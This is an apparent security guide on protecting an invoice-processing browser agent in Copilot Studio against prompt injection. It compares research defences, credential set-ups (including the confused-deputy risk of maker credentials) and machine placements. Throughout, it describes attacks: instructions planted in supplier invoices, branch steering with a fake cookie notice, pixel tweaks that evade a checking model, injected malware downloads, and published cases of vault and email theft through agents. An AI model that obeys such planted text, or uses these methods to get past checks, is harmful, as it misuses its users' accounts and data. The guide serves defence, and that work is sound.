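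Iqbal is less willing to trust a model's labels, so INTACT, the system in that October 2026 paper, relies on the record of which script wrote each element. It also shows the model one element at a time so that elements can't influence one another. The model determines whether the task needs that element, and ordinary software allows only the actions the element normally supports. If a paragraph contains an instruction to click a link elsewhere, the model can propose clicking only the paragraph, which does nothing. INTACT asks the user before it acts on anything from a third party.

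The researchers tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages, using a model they had told to obey injections. 12.8% of attacks got a step into INTACT's plan, compared with 73.1% for an agent that read the whole page at once. Each step that got into INTACT's plan would at most have led to a question to the user. Isolation lost functionality on 3.7% of the tasks, according to a model used as a judge, but nobody executed the plans, so the true loss could be different. Planning took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5, though running the calls in parallel might reduce that to about 12.5 seconds.

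INTACT would be a poor fit for the invoice agent. It trusts whatever the website itself delivers, so it would trust the suppliers' invoices that suppliers.example delivers. It also never carries text from one element to another, but the agent's whole job is to copy text from an invoice into a form.

### Planning before seeing the page

The invoice agent follows nearly the same steps every time, so another option is to fix those steps before it opens an invoice. Google DeepMind's CaMeL does this for agents that use text-based tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a screen.

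A planning model receives the user's task and writes a complete program without seeing the screen. A second model looks at the screen and gives the program the information it needs, such as where the "save" button is or whether a login page is open. The program uses this information to choose between branches the planner has already written. If an invoice contains an instruction to delete a ledger entry, the program doesn't delete it, because no branch contains that step.

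The planner has to anticipate many situations, so its plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, many of them for problems that never came up. On OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 tasks while watching the screen normally. With the plan written in advance, it solved 62 of them (57%) at least once in five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The 57% rate is achievable in practice only if someone can pick out the successful attempt, which is difficult if a failed one has already changed the ledger.

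Better planners produced better results, and the researchers used models from 2025, so current models would probably do better. The invoice agent's task is also more predictable than most OSWorld tasks.

An attacker can still mislead the model that looks at the screen, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Plans for web tasks usually include a branch that closes a cookie notice. The researchers made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The model returned the advertisement's position, and the program clicked it and opened the attacker's site.

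One check compared the screenshot with the page's code. It exposed simple fake notices but failed when the attacker also changed how the code described the advertisement. A second check used another, independent model to confirm the answer, but small changes to the advertisement's pixels got past that too. A stricter check caught more attacks but also blocked more legitimate actions.

The damage is limited to steps already in the plan. For the invoice agent, one of those steps is copying a value into the ledger, so an attacker who can make the model misread the amount can use that step alone to enter a wrong figure.

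### What an organisation can use now

Most of these systems are research prototypes.

| System | What someone has to prepare | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's origin limits and critic | Nothing for each site | Built into Gemini in Chrome, at first in a simpler form |
| ceLLMate | A map of each site's requests | Public code for a Chrome extension |
| SPIDES | Labels on each trusted site | Public code |
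| Untrusted Content Masking | Labels, by hand or by a model | Public code |
| CaMeL for computer use | Nothing for each site | Public code |
| Prismata | Nothing for each site | Research prototype |
| INTACT | Nothing for each site | Public code |

Chrome's protections are the easiest to get, but they come with Google's agent, so a company that uses Copilot Studio can't add them to Microsoft's tool. SPIDES doesn't suit Microsoft's tool either, because SPIDES works on a text version of the page and the tool works from screenshots.

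ceLLMate is the most promising of the prototypes for the invoice agent. It checks what leaves the browser, so it doesn't matter how the agent reads the page or which model it uses. The company would need to map only two sites, and it may be able to get a list of requests from the ledger's developers. It would also have to control the browser in order to install the extension, and maintain research code that nobody has promised to support.

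A company that already decrypts the agent's traffic at a proxy could write a few similar rules there without ceLLMate. For example, the proxy could block POST requests to the comment address on suppliers.example and to the delete address on ledger.example. The company should test those rules by trying to post a comment and delete an entry by hand, because a site may offer more than one way to do either.

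## Whose credentials the agent uses

A company can block deletions in the ledger with a proxy rule, but it is usually simpler to give the invoice agent a ledger account without delete permission. This works only if the agent uses that account, which can be hard to verify because a run often involves more than one sign-in.

### The machine and the websites

The agent needs a Windows account to sign in to the machine it works on, and often another account for each website it uses. Copilot Studio has one setting for the Windows account and another for the website accounts.

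The "Credentials to use" setting determines whether the agent accesses the machine with the maker's credentials or the end user's. "Stored credentials" is a list of usernames and passwords that the agent uses when a website or desktop application shows a sign-in prompt.

These settings can use different people's credentials. Suppose a clerk called Dana starts a run. The machine opens under Dana's Windows account, and the agent then signs in to ledger.example with a password that the agent's maker saved months ago. The ledger receives only the maker's username, so it applies the maker's permissions and records the new entry under the maker's name.

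Single sign-on lets a person sign in once and then open many websites without another password. Microsoft's *Use Cloud PC pool for computer use runs (preview)* says that the Windows sign-in also provides single sign-on on Cloud PC pools, which are groups of virtual Windows machines that Microsoft hosts and the customer manages. If the agent signs in to such a machine with the maker's account, it can probably open every website that accepts the maker's work account, even if nobody has stored a password. Microsoft therefore advises makers to secure the machine and set up access control. Websites with their own usernames, probably including suppliers.example, still require a password.

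### Maker-provided credentials

Microsoft describes maker-provided credentials, the default for computer use, as suitable for autonomous agents. They become a problem when the maker shares the agent, because everyone who uses it then gets the maker's access.

In February 2026, Microsoft included running agents on their maker's credentials in a list of ten common mistakes in setting up agents. The list says that Copilot Studio tools use end-user credentials by default, and that an automatic scan warns makers who try to switch to their own. But it also says that certain tools default to the maker's credentials, and computer use is evidently one of them. A maker who accepts that default never switches, so a company shouldn't count on the warning.

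Security engineers call this kind of flaw a confused deputy. The deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and uses that authority for them without checking whether they are entitled to it. In the standard example, a compiler had permission to write to a computer's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

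A clerk could similarly ask the invoice agent to look up a colleague's salary. The clerk's own account can't open the payroll system, but the agent uses its maker's account, which can. The clerk doesn't need to trick the model, because looking something up on an internal site is a normal request.

Suppose the maker can use 12 of the company's systems and each of the 40 clerks can use 3 of those 12. With end-user credentials, the agent gives each clerk access to 3 systems, for a total of 40 × 3 = 120 clerk-system pairs. With the maker's credentials, it gives each clerk access to all 12, for a total of 40 × 12 = 480. Sharing the agent with the maker's credentials therefore adds 360 pairs that nobody reviewed individually.

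The figure of 480 pairs applies if the agent can get into all 12 systems, through single sign-on or stored passwords. If the maker turns on access control and lists only the two websites the task needs, the agent can click and type in just those two, which leaves 80 pairs. But access control still lets unlisted sites open, so the agent might read out whatever the payroll system shows on its first page. The count also gives every pair the same weight, although the right to delete ledger entries could be worth more to an attacker than read access to five other systems.

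Suppliers also gain from the maker's access. A supplier with no account at the company who hijacks a run with an injected instruction can try 12 systems instead of 3.

The maker's access can also change, and the agent's changes with it. If the maker moves to the payroll department, all 40 clerks may gain access to salaries without anyone changing the agent. If the maker leaves and IT disables the account, the agent will probably stop working. Microsoft's list of mistakes includes agents whose owners have left and unused agents that still have a maker's sign-in attached. An attacker can call an unused agent as long as it remains published.

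### End-user credentials

With end-user credentials, the machine logs in with the account of the clerk who started the run. If the websites accept that account too, they apply the clerk's permissions, so the agent can't open payroll for a clerk who doesn't have access to it.

The ledger also records each entry under the name of the clerk who started the run, which makes mistakes easier to trace. When a clerk leaves, IT can disable that one account without affecting the other 39. With maker-provided credentials, IT would have to disable the maker's account after a suspected theft, which would stop the agent for everybody.

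The ledger still doesn't distinguish a clerk's own entries from the agent's, so someone could blame Dana for a false bank account that the agent entered because of an injection. Copilot Studio records who started each run, so an investigator can compare the times in its log with those in the ledger's. This won't settle who made the entry if Dana was working in the ledger during the run.

End-user credentials only partly solve the confused deputy problem. They stop clerks from using the maker's access, but a supplier who hijacks a clerk's run can still do anything that clerk's account can do. If the clerk can read email and change suppliers' bank details, the agent can do both while it runs under that account.

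An attacker may also get a more powerful account by trying repeatedly. Suppose one of the 40 clerks is a supervisor who can approve payments, and each invoice goes to a clerk at random, so it has a 2.5% chance of reaching the supervisor. If the injection always works, a supplier who plants it on 28 invoices has a better than even chance of running it with the supervisor's authority. The company can prevent this by keeping the supervisor from using the agent, or by having them approve payments from a separate account.

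Each clerk also needs access to the machine. An administrator or owner can share a Cloud PC pool with each person as a "User", who can run computer use on it, or as a "Co-owner", who can also edit, share and delete it. Clerks need only "User" access.

Unattended runs are harder to handle because no clerk is there to sign in when, for example, the agent starts at midnight to process the day's invoices. Kiser, in *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1*, describes a new option that lets an event start an agent with an end user's credentials. If the option works with computer use, an arriving invoice could start a run with Dana's credentials. But Dana might be asleep while the agent uses her full authority, so the option loses much of the benefit of having a person start the run.

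### Stored passwords under the end-user setting

Even if a maker switches to end-user credentials, clerks probably won't all work under their own names on websites with stored passwords.

Microsoft's documentation describes stored credentials as a separate setting. Each entry has one username and one password, and nothing in the description ties an entry to the person who starts the run. If the maker has stored a password for ledger.example, the agent most likely signs in to the same ledger account for all 40 clerks. They would then share the maker's rights in the ledger, where the damage would happen, even though they have separate Windows accounts.

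The company can check in a few minutes whether the agent uses a shared ledger account. Two clerks each have the agent create a test entry. If the ledger records both entries under the same name, the account is shared.

To get separate accounts on the websites as well, the company needs single sign-on for each site. It would then remove the stored password so the agent can't fall back on it. On a site without single sign-on, the clerks would have to share an account, or each would need their own copy of the agent with their own password.

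### An account for the agent itself

The agent can also have its own account with only the permissions its task needs. The invoice agent's account could view invoices on suppliers.example but not comment, and create entries in ledger.example but not edit or delete them. A hijacked run could then do less than any clerk can, though it could still create a false entry.

For the invoice company, the options compare as follows:

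| | Maker-provided | End-user | Agent's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems a hijacked run can use | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Clerk-system pairs through the agent | 480 | 120 | 80 |
| Name in the ledger | The maker | The clerk | The agent |
| Works with nobody present | Yes | Usually not | Yes |

The end-user column assumes that the websites also sign each clerk in separately.

Giving the agent its own account is the best choice here because every clerk needs the same two things from it. It also means that a ledger entry under the agent's name can't have been typed by a clerk, but an investigator would need Copilot Studio's records to find out which clerk started the run.

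Giving the agent its own account would be a bad choice if the agent shows employees their own payslips. The account would need access to everybody's payslips, and any employee might get the agent to show someone else's. This is the same confused deputy problem that arises when an agent uses its maker's credentials. End-user credentials are better when different people should see different data.

Microsoft now offers several kinds of identity for agents, not all of which can be used to sign in to a website. According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, every new Copilot Studio agent automatically gets an Entra Agent ID, which is an entry in Microsoft's directory of users and programs. Microsoft's pages give conflicting start dates for this, May and July 2026. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that the agent's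 owner becomes the identity's sponsor, so that somebody is accountable for it. An Agent ID helps administrators track the agent but doesn't give it a username on ledger.example.

In *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, Moore (2026) announced agent accounts in October for agents that belong to the organisation and stay in use when employees change jobs. According to KBY Technologies, the accounts are in preview and give an agent its own mailbox and a presence in Teams, Microsoft's chat application. The invoice agent needs neither, and a mailbox would give strangers another way to inject instructions.

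It isn't clear whether an agent account can run computer use. Cloud PC pools are built on Windows 365 for Agents, where Microsoft says agents use a dedicated account, separate from human users, and each agent can access only resources explicitly assigned to it. But the Cloud PC pool page says that only an Entra user account can run computer use, and that the same account must own the tool's connection (the saved link to the machine).

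Until Microsoft clarifies this, it is safer to create an ordinary Entra user account just for the agent. Whoever sets up the agent would probably have to sign in as that account to create the connection, and leave the setting on maker-provided credentials. Despite the setting's name, the agent would have none of the maker's personal access, as long as the stored passwords also belong to accounts made for the agent.

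A separate account still needs narrow permissions. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes Copilot Actions, an experimental agent for Windows 11 that runs under its own Windows account, which makes its work distinguishable from the user's. In the preview, that account could still reach some of the user's personal folders, such as Documents and Downloads. The invoice agent's permissions depend largely on the roles each website offers. If ledger.example has only "clerk" and "administrator" roles, the agent will get every right a clerk has, and the company may need request rules like those in the previous section to block the rights the agent doesn't need.

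Administrators should also check which sign-in policies apply. Entra's Conditional Access can refuse a sign-in based on factors such as the device. Microsoft says that agents with their own user identities come under the same policy mechanisms as people, but KBY Technologies points out that a policy aimed at users doesn't apply to agent user accounts, so a company needs a separate policy for those. The company also needs the right licences, and Conditional Access doesn't work while Microsoft's simpler "Security defaults" are on.

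### Blocking maker-provided credentials

The switch that stops makers from using their own credentials is in the Power Platform admin center, under "Control maker credential options". It applies to a whole environment (a container for a team's agents and data) or a group of environments. Microsoft's 2026 release plan lists September 3, 2025 as the start of the public preview, nearly a year before the general release.

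Microsoft says that turning this setting on immediately switches every tool to end-user credentials for every agent in the environment, including those already in use, and that users will have to sign in when they next start a conversation. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is there to sign in.

The block would therefore probably also stop an invoice agent that has its own account, if the company set up that account through the maker-provided option. That would be undesirable, because the agent's account has fewer rights than any clerk's. The company could block the option everywhere except in a separate environment for such agents, and restrict who can build there. That environment has to be outside any group that has the block, because a group's setting overrides those of its environments.

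Microsoft's page on the control doesn't name computer use, but it refers to "all tools", which ought to include it, and gives connectors, built-in actions and automated flows as examples. The page says that the control prevents "any type of stored credentials, including API keys". Taken literally, this would disable the website passwords saved in the computer use tool and solve the problem of clerks sharing a ledger account. But the sentence may refer only to connectors. An administrator can find out by turning on the block in a test environment and checking whether an agent can still sign in to a website with a stored password.

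A newer control still lets makers use their own credentials but, according to a notice reposted by itelio, prevents people from sharing agents that rely on these or other unsafe identities. The notice gives July 24, 2026 as the preview date, and Microsoft planned the general release for September. The control would suit an employee who has built a background agent for their own work, because the agent could keep running as long as nobody else used it.

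Before choosing either control, an administrator can find out how many agents it would affect. Microsoft Defender has ready-made searches for published agents that use their author's sign-in, agents whose owners' accounts are disabled, and unused connections.

### From the vault to the sign-in page

An agent with its own account on suppliers.example still needs a password, unless the site supports single sign-on. In Copilot Studio, the password reaches the sign-in page roughly like this:

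1. The maker enters a username and chooses where to keep the password. With internal storage, they type the password into the tool, and Power Platform encrypts it. With Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's storage service for secrets, they enter only the vault's details and the name of the secret.
2. The maker enters the login domain, for example suppliers.example. This tells the tool where it may use the password.
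3. During a run, the agent opens the site and a sign-in prompt appears.
4. The tool supplies the username and password it holds for that site.
5. The site checks them and sends the browser a cookie, and the password has no further role in that session.

Binding the password to a domain protects against fake sign-in pages. Suppose the agent believes a claim in an invoice that the portal has moved, and opens a perfect copy of the sign-in page at the new address. A clerk might type the password there, but the tool shouldn't enter it, because the domain doesn't match.

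A wildcard weakens this protection, as it does in an allowlist. If suppliers.example gives each supplier its own page, such as northfield.suppliers.example, an entry for *.suppliers.example would cover those pages too. A supplier that can put a sign-in form on its page might then receive the agent's password and could use it to sign in from its own computer, where none of the company's allowlists or network filters apply. Makers should enter the exact host of the sign-in page, with a separate entry for each host if the agent needs more than one.

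Even an exact entry covers every page on the host. If the site lets users add their own forms to its pages, those forms have the same domain as the real sign-in page, so checking the domain can't distinguish them.

#### What the model sees

Microsoft says that stored credentials are encrypted and "never exposed to the AI model". An injection can't make a model reveal a password it never received. This design differs from letting an agent operate a password manager as its owner would, which is how Zenity's attackers got a whole 1Password vault through Comet.

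The password could still appear in a screenshot. Password fields normally show dots, but many sign-in pages have a button that reveals the password. If the agent clicked it after the tool had filled in the password and before the page submitted it, the next screenshot would contain the password, and the stored logs might too. Microsoft doesn't describe a safeguard for this case. A tester can check for the problem by using a throwaway password and telling the agent to click the button.

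Microsoft warns that stored passwords might not work with some desktop applications, including Java programs, games, command-line tools and applications that run through Citrix, a remote desktop system. A maker who has this problem may be tempted to write the password in the agent's instructions instead. The model would then read it on every run, and anyone allowed to view the agent's design could read it too. Microsoft lists writing passwords into agents as a common mistake, partly because a company's normal rules for changing passwords don't cover those passwords.

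Sites that require a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, cause a similar problem. The tool's entries have fields for a username and password but not for a code, so an unattended run would probably stop there. Turning off the second check would let the agent continue, but it would also make a stolen password much more useful. It would be better to ask the site's operator whether it can restrict the agent's account to the company's network addresses instead.

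#### The session after sign-in

Even if a vault hides the password from the model, a hijacked agent can do anything the account allows once the site has sent its session cookie. The vault would therefore not stop the invoice agent from making false entries.

The session can also outlast the password. If the company suspects a theft and changes the password in the vault, some sites end all sessions, but others keep accepting the old cookie until it expires or someone signs the session out. The company should find out how suppliers.example and ledger.example handle this before an emergency. Having the agent sign out at the end of each run helps, though a run that crashes won't get that far. Resetting the machine after each run removes the cookie from it, as the next section explains.

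#### Choosing a vault

Internal storage takes no preparation, so it is reasonable for a trial. Azure Key Vault needs an administrator to register Power Platform with the company's Azure subscription and set permissions on the vault, but it lets the company keep all its agents' passwords in one place, under the same rules as its other secrets.

The choice between Key Vault and internal storage matters when a company needs to withdraw a password. Stored credentials can serve several agents, and makers can also build a computer use tool once and add it to many agents. Microsoft's *Add standalone computer use tools to agents and agent flows (preview)* says that each agent receives an independent copy of the tool, and that later changes to the original don't affect the copies. If a maker deletes a password from the original, the copies probably still have it. With Key Vault, the copies should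 all refer to the same secret, so changing or disabling it in the vault should affect them all. If the password is in internal storage, somebody may have to find and edit each copy. Changing the password on the website itself works in either case.

Power Automate, the Microsoft product that manages the machines for computer use, has a similar feature for Windows sign-ins. Microsoft's *Create an Azure Key Vault credential* explains how to create credentials in Power Automate and share them with colleagues. According to *Announcing Azure Key Vault credentials for desktop flow connections (preview)*, colleagues can use a shared credential without seeing the password, and connections pick up a new password when someone changes it in the vault. Hiding the password doesn't limit what colleagues can do with the account, so sharing a credential creates the same extra clerk-system pairs as sharing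 an agent.

Power Automate also works with CyberArk, a third-party credential broker, which holds passwords and supplies them to software when they are needed. Microsoft's *Power Automate* (2024) notice says Power Automate fetches the password from CyberArk during a run and doesn't store it. As with Key Vault, the company can change the password without updating each connection.

The CyberArk feature covers the Windows sign-in on machines that run desktop flows, which are Power Automate's scripted automations. For website passwords, computer use offers only internal storage and Key Vault. A company that keeps its passwords in CyberArk would need a second copy of the suppliers.example password for the agent and would have to update both whenever the password changes.

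## Where the browser runs and who manages the machine

An agent whose account has limited permissions can still do damage through the machine it uses. The machine may hold files and cookies from earlier runs, and its network connection may give access to internal systems unrelated to the agent's work on invoices.

Most agents' browsers run in one of four places:

| Placement | What a hijacked run can reach | What survives on the machine | Who can set policy |
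|---|---|---|---|
| The user's everyday browser | Every site the user is signed in to, and sometimes local files and programs | Everything | The employer, if it manages the device |
| A vendor's hosted browser | Public websites, and any account the agent signs in to | Depends on the vendor | Mostly the vendor |
| A cloud machine the customer manages | The same, plus company services that accept the machine's Windows account | Nothing, if the machine resets | The customer |
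| A machine the customer owns | The same, plus whatever is on its local network | Everything, unless the customer rebuilds it | The customer |

### The user's everyday browser

Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, works in the user's own copy of Edge. When a task needs a website, Cowork opens a hidden tab with the user's cookies and single sign-on. Microsoft presents this as a limit, saying "The agent has the same reach you do, never more." But a clerk at the invoice company can reach work email and perhaps a payroll portal, which the agent doesn't need for entering invoices.

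The company's existing controls on Edge still apply, including web filtering and Conditional Access. Microsoft says Cowork also respects the organisation's allowlists and blocklists. Those lists have to suit a person's whole job, though, because restricting Edge on a clerk's laptop to two websites would stop most of the clerk's other work.

Cookies and passwords stay on the user's device, which helps protect them if someone breaks into Cowork's servers, but a hijacked agent can still use the sessions on the device. Cowork asks for approval before it submits personal data or changes something. Microsoft describes the feature as generally available, but it stays off until an administrator enables it.

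Anthropic has a separate product, also called Cowork, that can use the user's own Chrome or a built-in browser that starts without the user's tabs and logins. Anthropic warns that anything the user signs in to in the built-in browser remains available to Claude in later sessions on that computer. If a user signs in to an online shop in March, an attacker who hijacks a run in June could use the same login session, provided the shop still accepts it.

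Microsoft's security researchers advise against running OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines, on an ordinary workstation. They recommend a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer that the company treats as disposable. OpenClaw can download and run code, so the advice applies less strongly to an agent that works in a browser tab. It is still relevant, because Zenity's attacks on Comet, Gemini and Edge got from the browser to the user's machine.

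Employees may install such agents without asking. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview feature of Intune that finds agents on company devices. The feature marks any device with an unapproved agent as noncompliant, and Conditional Access then blocks that device from accessing company data.

### Copilot Studio's three options

In Copilot Studio, the maker chooses among three kinds of Windows machine: the hosted browser, a Cloud PC pool, or one of the company's own machines.

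The hosted browser runs on a Microsoft-managed machine with Edge and the applications built into Windows. The machine isn't joined to the customer's Entra directory, and the customer's Intune policies don't apply to it. Microsoft says the hosted browser doesn't support access to enterprise resources or custom desktop applications.

It also has little capacity. Microsoft allows each user one active session, and a second one fails instead of waiting. At busy times, sessions can fail for everyone. If the invoice agent's 200 runs take five minutes each and fall within an eight-hour day, about two are in progress at a time on average. If Microsoft counts all runs on the maker's credentials as one user's, many will fail.

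A Cloud PC pool also runs in Microsoft's cloud, but its machines are joined to the customer's directory and enrolled in Intune. According to Microsoft, a pool grows with the workload up to ten machines, and an environment can have up to five pools. An administrator can turn off Cloud PC pools for an environment.

The third option is a Windows machine that the company owns and manages. Someone has to install Power Automate for desktop with its browser extension, register the machine, and turn on "Enable for computer use" in its settings. Microsoft advises dedicating the machine to computer use so that nothing interrupts the agent. This also improves security, because the machine then has no employee's files or open email on it for a hijacked agent to reach.

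Runs on the same owned machine wait in a queue. One machine would need 16 hours and 40 minutes for the day's 200 runs, so the invoice company would need three machines to keep up during office hours.

Not all of these options have left preview:

| Option | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Computer use tool | Generally available since May 13, 2026 |
| Hosted browser | Preview in June 2026 |
| Cloud PC pool | Preview in June 2026, possibly released since |
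| Owned machine | No separate preview label |
| Access to on-premises applications from Cloud PCs | Preview in November 2026 |
| Cloud PCs that don't reset | Private preview in November 2026 |

Microsoft's naming makes it unclear whether Cloud PC pools are still in preview. The hosted browser and the pools both run on Windows 365 for Agents, which Microsoft (2026) released in the week of June 1. Copilot Studio's documentation still labelled both options as previews later that month. In November, Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) said that makers could use the platform for computer use in Copilot Studio "today", but it did not mention pools. An administrator should check the label in the product before moving the invoice agent to a pool.

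### One Cloud PC session

Microsoft divides a session on Windows 365 for Agents into five phases. With the checks that Microsoft lists for each phase, a session for the invoice agent would go like this:

1. **Prepare.** An administrator creates a pool and chooses its region, the size of its machines and the image, which is the copy of Windows that every machine starts from. The administrator also assigns the agents that may use the pool. Windows 365 creates the machines, joins them to Entra and enrols them in Intune.
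2. **Acquire.** The agent requests a machine. The service checks that the pool is assigned to this agent's identity and reserves one machine for the session.
3. **Connect.** Entra issues tokens, which are short pieces of data that prove the agent's identity. Conditional Access checks the identity and the state of the machine before it lets the agent use company resources.
4. **Act.** The agent reads the invoice and fills in the ledger. Windows and Edge enforce the company's Intune policies, and the platform records the agent's actions. A person can watch the screen and take over.
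5. **Release.** The session ends when the agent finishes, when a policy stops it, or after 30 minutes without a request. The service destroys all credentials and tokens and returns the machine to its original state. If a machine failed a health check during the session, the service quarantines and replaces it.

Microsoft says the tokens work only on the machine that received them, so a thief who copies one to another device gains little.

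Some of this may not apply to Copilot Studio. Microsoft says the platform resets machines after every session, but its instructions for Cloud PC pools don't mention a reset. The pools probably do reset, because they run on the same platform.

The company can test this by having the agent save a file and sign in to a test website, then checking whether the file and the login are still there in later runs. Finding neither in one later run proves little, because that run may have used a different machine from the pool. The same test is worth running in the hosted browser.

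Sessions also have no maximum length. Any request from the agent restarts the 30-minute timer, and Microsoft suggests that developers keep a waiting session open with a trivial request, such as asking for the screen size. This is useful for jobs that take days, but the machine doesn't reset during that time. If the invoice agent handled a day's 200 invoices in one session, malware from the first could affect the other 199. Starting a new session for each invoice would prevent that but add some waiting.

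### What a reset removes

An attacker might inject an instruction for the agent to download an "invoice viewer" that is really malware. The program could then record the screen and copy the cookie for suppliers.example. It could keep doing this for months on an owned machine that nobody rebuilds, whereas the reset on a Cloud PC deletes the program along with the browser's cookies and downloads.

A reset also helps when there is no attacker. If the agent saves a confidential invoice in the Downloads folder during one clerk's run, the reset deletes it before another clerk starts the agent.

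But the reset comes only after the run. If malware sends the suppliers.example cookie to an attacker in the first minute, the attacker can use it from another computer, even after the reset, until the website ends the session. The replay protection covers Entra's tokens but probably not the cookies of an outside website with its own passwords.

Many attacks need no malware. An agent can enter a false bank account in the ledger using only Edge and a valid user account. The machine still passes its health checks, and resetting it does not remove the false entry from the ledger.

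An attacker can also change settings that outlast the machine. Microsoft's OpenClaw guidance lists new OAuth consents, which give another program permission to use an account, among the ways an attacker can keep control. The online service stores the consent, so replacing the machine doesn't remove it. After a suspected hijack, the company needs to check the agent's accounts for new consents, sharing links and forwarding rules.

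A reset restores the original image, so if that image contains an old version of Edge or a password in a text file, every new session will too.

A company that owns the machine can imitate a reset by running the agent in a virtual machine and restoring a saved copy every night. Malware would then last a day at most, though the agent could do 200 runs in that time. Restoring the copy after each run would be safer but slower. For OpenClaw, Microsoft's researchers recommend reinstalling regularly, and immediately if the agent behaves strangely.

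Persistent Cloud PCs, which Microsoft is testing with selected customers, would not have this protection. They suit agents that need to keep their work on the machine, but the invoice agent doesn't need to do that.

### How management makes other controls enforceable

Joining a machine to Entra gives it an identity that company services can recognise. Enrolling it in Intune lets the company send it settings and check whether it still has them. Conditional Access uses both to block any machine that fails the check from accessing company resources.

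Several of the controls in earlier sections depend on this arrangement:

| Control | What management adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser policy | Intune sends Edge's allowlist to every machine in the pool | Other programs' connections |
| Application control | Windows refuses to start unapproved programs | Misuse of approved ones, such as Edge |
| Network rules | A filter checks internet traffic against the company's rules | Leaks through a permitted site |
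| Endpoint detection | Security software reports suspicious programs and connections | Ordinary clicks with bad intent |

Someone could set the same browser policy by hand on a single unmanaged machine, but that isn't practical for a pool that creates machines as the workload grows. An update or rebuild may also remove a manual setting without anyone noticing.

The agent's Windows account shouldn't have administrator rights, or a hijacked run might remove the restrictions.

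Network rules are harder to apply to a Cloud PC pool than to a machine the company owns. The pools use Microsoft's network, so the company can't simply put its own firewall between them and the internet. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* describes an alternative, Global Secure Access, which routes the machine's internet traffic through filters that the company controls. The filters can block websites by address or category and inspect traffic for threats.

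Enrolment alone does very little to secure a machine. An enrolled machine with no allowlist can open any website. Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's endpoint detection software, can run on a Cloud PC but has to be set up. In June 2026, Microsoft was still developing a security baseline (a set of recommended Intune settings) for agents' machines. Before the first real run, the company should have the agent try to open an unlisted website and start a program such as PowerShell, and confirm that both attempts fail.

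Conditional Access protects only services that sign people in through Entra. If suppliers.example has its own passwords, it will accept the agent's password from any computer. Device compliance also covers only a machine's settings, such as encryption and current antivirus software, so a machine stays compliant even while a hijacked agent on it copies a competitor's prices.

### Remote browsers from Amazon and OpenAI

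Amazon's hosted browser gives the customer more control than Microsoft's. AWS's *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* describes a Chrome browser that runs on Amazon's machines and resets after each session. A session lasts 15 minutes by default and can run for up to eight hours.

Unlike a Windows 365 session, it ends when its time is up, even if the agent is still active. The invoice company could set a ten-minute limit, which would give a five-minute run time to spare but leave an attacker little time.

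AWS's *Session management* says that each session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate memory and files. AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory when the session ends, so one user's session can't read another's data. A record can still remain, because the same guide gives a 30-day retention period for session data. That guide, from September 2025, labels the service a preview, but the current one doesn't.

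The customer can use a ready-made browser, which is quicker, or create a custom one. Only a custom browser lets the customer choose network settings or, according to AWS, enforce the managed policies described earlier. A custom browser can have a role that gives it access to other Amazon services. That role should allow only what the agent needs, which might be just saving recordings.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, Browser, and Code Interpreter add support for VPC* (2025) announced that customers can also connect the browser to a private network. Internal websites often use certificates that ordinary browsers don't recognise, so AWS lets customers install their own certificates. With both features, the agent can use an internal ledger without running on a machine that belongs to the company's directory. But a hijacked agent can also reach the private network, so the company needs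 firewall rules that allow connections only to the ledger.

OpenAI's remote browser is part of a finished product, the ChatGPT agent, and runs on machines that OpenAI manages, as Operator's did. When the agent launched in July 2025, website cookies could stay in its browser between tasks until they expired or the user deleted the browsing data. A later task could therefore start with sessions that an Amazon browser would have discarded.

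This isolation kept Rehberger's attack on Operator away from the files on the user's laptop, but did not stop the attack from taking a private email address from a site where the test user was signed in.

### When a managed machine is safer

Microsoft advises customers to run computer use in "trusted, isolated environments", but these two aims can conflict. Company services trust a joined machine, so an attacker who hijacks a run on that machine can get into more of those services than from an unjoined one.

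Some of this access comes from the account used to sign in. SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents, is on the public internet, but only people with a company account can open it. A Cloud PC signed in with such an account can open it, even though the machine is on Microsoft's network.

An agent can also gain access through the network its machine is on. An old internal database, for example, might accept any computer in the office without a password. A machine the organization owns and keeps in the office could connect to it, while a Cloud PC normally couldn't. Microsoft's November preview narrows this difference by letting agents on Cloud PCs use on-premises applications.

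For the invoice company, suppose that both websites are on the public internet and that all 12 of the maker's systems accept single sign-on:

| Set-up | Company systems a hijacked run can use | Can it send data to collector.example? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted browser, with passwords for the two websites | 2 | Yes |
| Cloud PC, maker's account, no policies | 12 | Yes |
| Cloud PC, agent's own account, no policies | 2 | Yes |
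| Cloud PC, agent's own account, Edge allowlist | 2 | No |

The count for the agent's own account leaves out anything open to every company account, such as an intranet page, so the true number may be higher.

Moving the agent from the hosted browser to a Cloud PC with the maker's account makes the company less safe, even though the company now manages the machine. Customer management reduces exposure only in the last row, where the narrow account keeps the number of systems at two and the allowlist, which the company couldn't enforce in the hosted browser, prevents the leak.

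A vendor's isolated browser is safer when an agent works on public websites and needs no valuable account, especially if nobody will maintain policies. For example, an attacker who hijacks an agent that collects published prices gets public information and a temporary machine. Microsoft's hosted browser would be adequate for a trial, and Amazon's would suit regular use better.

A managed cloud machine is safer if the agent has to sign in to company services or handle confidential data. This assumes that the agent has its own account and that the policies are in place before the first run. If the company plans to add the policies later, it should keep the agent off joined machines until then.

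A company-owned machine makes sense when the job needs something no cloud machine can use, such as accounting software on a server in the office. The company should put the machine on a separate part of its network, where it can connect only to that server and the allowlisted websites.

The everyday browser is best kept for small tasks on pages the user has open, with the user watching. It is a poor choice for reading suppliers' invoices.

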